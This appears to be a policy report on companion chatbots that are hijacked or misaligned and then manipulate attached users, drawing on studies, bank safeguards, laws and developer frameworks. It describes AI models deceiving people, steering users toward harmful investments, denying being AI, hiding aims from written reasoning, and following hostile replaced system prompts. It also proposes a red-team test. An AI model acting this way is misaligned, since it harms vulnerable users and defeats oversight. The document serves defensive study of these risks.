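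Hijacked conversations are hard to detect reliably if they are rare. Suppose that a hijacker controls one conversation in 10,000, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 that were hijacked and about 10,000 that were not, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The detector would do much better if it checked only conversations in which the chatbot asks for money, a document or secrecy, because an honest companion chatbot seldom does.

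Smith and colleagues tested how such flags affect users. They had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. Everyone used the same chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as very risky investments. About half also had an interface called DISARM.

After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether it applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click the tag to see the flagged phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve. At any time, they could also open a summary that counted the tactics used so far. The researchers had dropped an earlier version with a permanent side panel because people in a pilot study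 found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

Participants rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. This is among the strongest results for any safeguard against manipulation by a chatbot. Because participants were randomly assigned, the reduction can be attributed to the interface.

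But DISARM's flags came from the manipulative chatbot, which had to write down the tactic it would use before each reply, rather than from a detector. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, which is close to chance.

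A provider would sometimes have something like the chatbot's plan, whereas a scammer would keep his instructions secret. If a hijacker has rewritten the system prompt, the provider can read the new instructions, and a second model could compare each reply with them. But a scheming model might leave its aim out of its written reasoning, or give an innocent reason for each request, as Mythos 5 did when it argued that a real programmer was simulated. So the version of DISARM that worked would help mainly against hijackers, and it would have to run outside their control.

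The experiment also lacked a group that saw only the opening notice, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which part of the interface was responsible for the effect. People may have resisted because they had read that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the tags may have added little. A group with tags on randomly chosen replies would help show whether the tags mattered. A test with an honest chatbot would help show whether the interface also makes people reject good advice, which would be harmful.

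DISARM lowered participants' belief in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. About 40% of the messages they sent before or after the warning continued the conversation without resistance, and fewer than 5% confronted the chatbot about its motives. The labels on sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues had a similarly limited effect.

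Everyone in the DISARM study had to send at least seven messages, so nobody could leave early, which would have been the safest response. Smith and colleagues worry that this kind of interface could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator. That risk seems greater for an attached user, who already wants to stay. The participants also had no bond with the chatbot, whereas someone who loves a companion chatbot might dismiss the tags as false accusations.

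A trusted person outside the conversation has no emotional bond with the chatbot. American brokers already have to ask customers for the name of someone to contact if the broker suspects exploitation, and a companion app could do the same. The app might only need to alert this contact when the companion asked for money or secrecy, and the contact would not need to read the chats. A hijacker would try to replace the contact first, so any change of contact should take effect only after a few days.

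The evidence for involving an outside contact comes from scams and religious groups, where ties to outsiders often helped people leave. Jean Booth and Wongbandue, however, ignored theirs. The contact should probably be someone who can ask questions without condemning the companion. They could help against all three attackers if they learn of the request in time. In a scam, the bank or messaging service would have to alert them.

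### Less damage

A check made when someone sends money or shares secrets works regardless of who controls the chatbot. Banks have the most experience with such checks, because romance-scam victims make the payments themselves and these look like any other payments.

In Britain, bank branch staff who suspect fraud can call the police to speak to the customer. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, has credited this scheme with preventing tens of millions of pounds of losses a year. That figure counts stopped payments, and some victims may have paid later by another route. Since October 2024, banks have also been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before.

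In the same month, a new rule required banks to refund most people tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back more than 80% of the money lost in cases the rule covered during its first three months. That figure doesn't show whether the rule prevented fraud, but the rule gives both banks a reason to stop fraudulent payments. Operators of companion apps have no comparable reason to prevent a hijacking.

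Banks often can't stop romance fraud just by asking customers about their payments. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed banks' handling of this fraud in 2025, it found that banks had missed warning signs, but also that many victims had misled their bank about what a payment was for. Scammers coach people to do this. A compromised companion chatbot could coach them better, because it could suggest each answer on the user's phone during the bank's call.

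Singapore has gone further by letting police, since July 2025, order banks to restrict a person's accounts for 30 days at a time. Police can do this if they believe the person is about to pay a scammer and nobody can persuade the person not to. This would protect people like Booth, who paid despite half knowing the truth. But it also lets the state overrule adults about their own money, which is hard to justify unless the evidence of a scam is strong.

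A delay helps only if something happens during it, such as a conversation with a relative or a check of the story.

Victims also tend to send money in instalments. Suppose that a victim makes nine payments and the bank has an independent one-in-five chance of stopping each. The chance that it stops at least one is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. In practice the checks won't be independent, since someone who has lied to the bank once has an answer ready for the next time. But a victim can send a confidential file in a single message, which leaves only one chance to stop it.

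Employers can therefore do more to protect secrets than chatbot companies can. They can require a second person's approval before anyone copies sensitive files, and block uploads from work computers, though neither measure stops an employee from photographing a screen. Travel has no equivalent of a bank, which can stop a payment. A chatbot's operator could bar it from giving out street addresses for meetings, which would have helped Wongbandue, but a hijacker would remove that rule unless separate software enforced it.

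### What the law requires

Fraud and breaking into accounts are already crimes, with or without special rules for chatbots. Those rules mostly concern the company that provides the chatbot. They matter here if they make the chatbot harder to compromise or require the company to act when something has gone wrong.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but does not list loneliness. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

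The ban covers using a system as well as selling it, and it applies whether distortion is the aim or only the effect. European Commission guidelines extend it to systems that pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, as the models of Williams and colleagues did. A misaligned model could therefore fall under Article 5. The provider's position is less clear if a system is hijacked, because the Act's preamble makes an exception for outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. However, so many accounts have been stolen that a provider would struggle to argue that a stolen password was unforeseeable.

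Akbulut and colleagues argue that a definition based on significant harm is too narrow for testing models before release, partly because small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the models that the apps run on. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess their most capable models for four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That definition might cover an official recruited by his companion chatbot, but it would not cover the man in the opening example. Misaligned models come under a separate risk, loss of control, and signatories must also protect their models against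 theft. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

American laws on companion chatbots concentrate on children and suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that a companion is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. Operators must have a procedure for handling suicidal messages. They must also remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexual content for those users. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), and annual reports to the state begin in July 2027.

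An earlier version of the bill came closer to addressing the exploitation of attachment. In July 2025, according to a California Assembly analysis, it still required regular outside audits and steps to prevent companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps gamblers playing. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and the final law contains neither provision.

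California added a second law in September 2026. It sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law. The alert makes involving the trusted outside person a legal requirement, but only for children at risk of self-harm.

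New York's law protects adults too. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (State of New York, 2025) requires companions to give every user a notice at the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and again every three hours. Companions must also have a procedure for suicidal messages, and the state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The duty to give notice began on 5 November 2025 (State of New York, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025).

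New York's definition of an AI companion may exclude the general-purpose chatbots that most people use when they turn to AI for company. To meet the definition, a system has to remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and the makers of general-purpose chatbots could claim that exemption. California's definition is broader, covering any system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship.

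Washington will regulate manipulation more directly from 1 January 2027. The version in Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from claiming to be human, even when asked. For minors, it also lists manipulative techniques that operators must take steps to prevent, including feigning loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, encouraging secrecy from parents, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. A similar list would be useful for adults, because auditors can check for the behaviour it describes without having to prove intent.

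Oregon, Idaho and Nebraska also passed laws on AI companions in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California's SB 243 lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement in the Washington and Oregon laws.

China's rules come closest to addressing the threat in this report. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers may not draw out trade secrets or personal information, flatter users into emotional dependence that damages their relationships, or use psychological manipulation to lead them into irrational decisions that harm their interests. The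 requests for an office document and a loan in the opening example would probably both break these rules.

Several duties would also make a hijacking harder or limit the damage. Providers must encrypt chats, control access to them and protect training data from poisoning (the planting of harmful examples). They must reassess safety when new technology significantly changes a service. If a provider finds a user facing a major loss of property, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect at registration. No other law described here treats financial loss as an emergency.

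That protection requires companies to monitor private conversations, because they can't spot a large financial loss any other way. A government that wanted to read those conversations could use the monitoring already in place. The duty also relies on the provider to carry it out, and the provider may be the attacker.

Under the full text of China's rules for AI companions, all users get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and users who show signs of dependence get additional pop-ups. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists the two-hour reminder among the measures for dependent users. The firm thinks the rules are unlikely to reach providers based abroad, so they may not cover a foreign companion that tries to recruit Chinese officials. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities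 can also close a service.

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover a hijacked chatbot? | Does it cover a misaligned model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | The hijacker, yes; the provider perhaps | Probably, if significant harm is likely |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 (voluntary) | Partly, through model security | Yes, as a risk to assess |
| New York | November 2025 | No | Only for suicidal messages |
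| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | No | Only for self-harm and sexual content |
| China | July 2026 | Partly, through security and emergency duties | Yes, through bans on what it may do |
| Washington | January 2027 | No specific duty | Partly, mainly for minors |

Just Security describes the Chinese rules as an attempt to regulate attachment itself, and argues that the United States should treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age. Older people's heavy losses to romance scams support including adults. It is too early to tell whether the Chinese approach works, because the rules have been in force for less than five months. A ban on manipulation also depends on providers being able to recognise it, and the trouble with DISARM's text classifier suggests that they do so poorly.

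### What the developers have promised

Leading developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for before releasing a model. They disagree about whether manipulation belongs there.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The company said the addition built on its research into how AI manipulates people. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the threshold, and Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind the manipulation results it published with the model.

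The framework addresses severe, large-scale harm, so it would suit an attempt to sway an election better than a plan to exploit a few attached users. Those experiments also lasted just one conversation. A model could stay below the threshold with strangers and still greatly influence people who had talked to it every day for a year.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The revised framework tracks only severe harms that are measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This reasoning has some merit, because opinions can change back and a capability threshold is a poor tool against propaganda. But it applies less well when manipulation leads someone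 to leak a secret, because a leak can't be undone.

Six months later, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, so it now checks whether ChatGPT encourages an unhealthy bond. It tests persuasion separately, and neither set of tests covers what somebody could do with an existing bond.

Anthropic said in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that it had made no commitments on highly persuasive models because it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood". It has instead put rules against manipulation into the document that describes how Claude should behave, a new version of which it published in January 2026. The document says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Anthropic's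 reason is that people should return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

Under the same document, a business may give Claude a different name and personality, but may not make it manipulate users against their interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. This is the only one of the three approaches that addresses the point in the opening example when somebody replaces the instructions. If training made the rule reliable, Claude would refuse a hijacker who controlled only the system prompt. But the older Claude 3.7's denials of being an AI, and Mythos 5's deception of a real programmer, suggest that Anthropic has not yet achieved this.

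A developer could test whether a model would exploit a user's attachment by giving it months of affectionate chat history, replacing the system prompt with a hostile one and counting how often the model follows the hostile instructions. The test needs no human participants, so nobody has to be deceived. It would show how often users would have to refuse the model's requests, but not whether they would comply.
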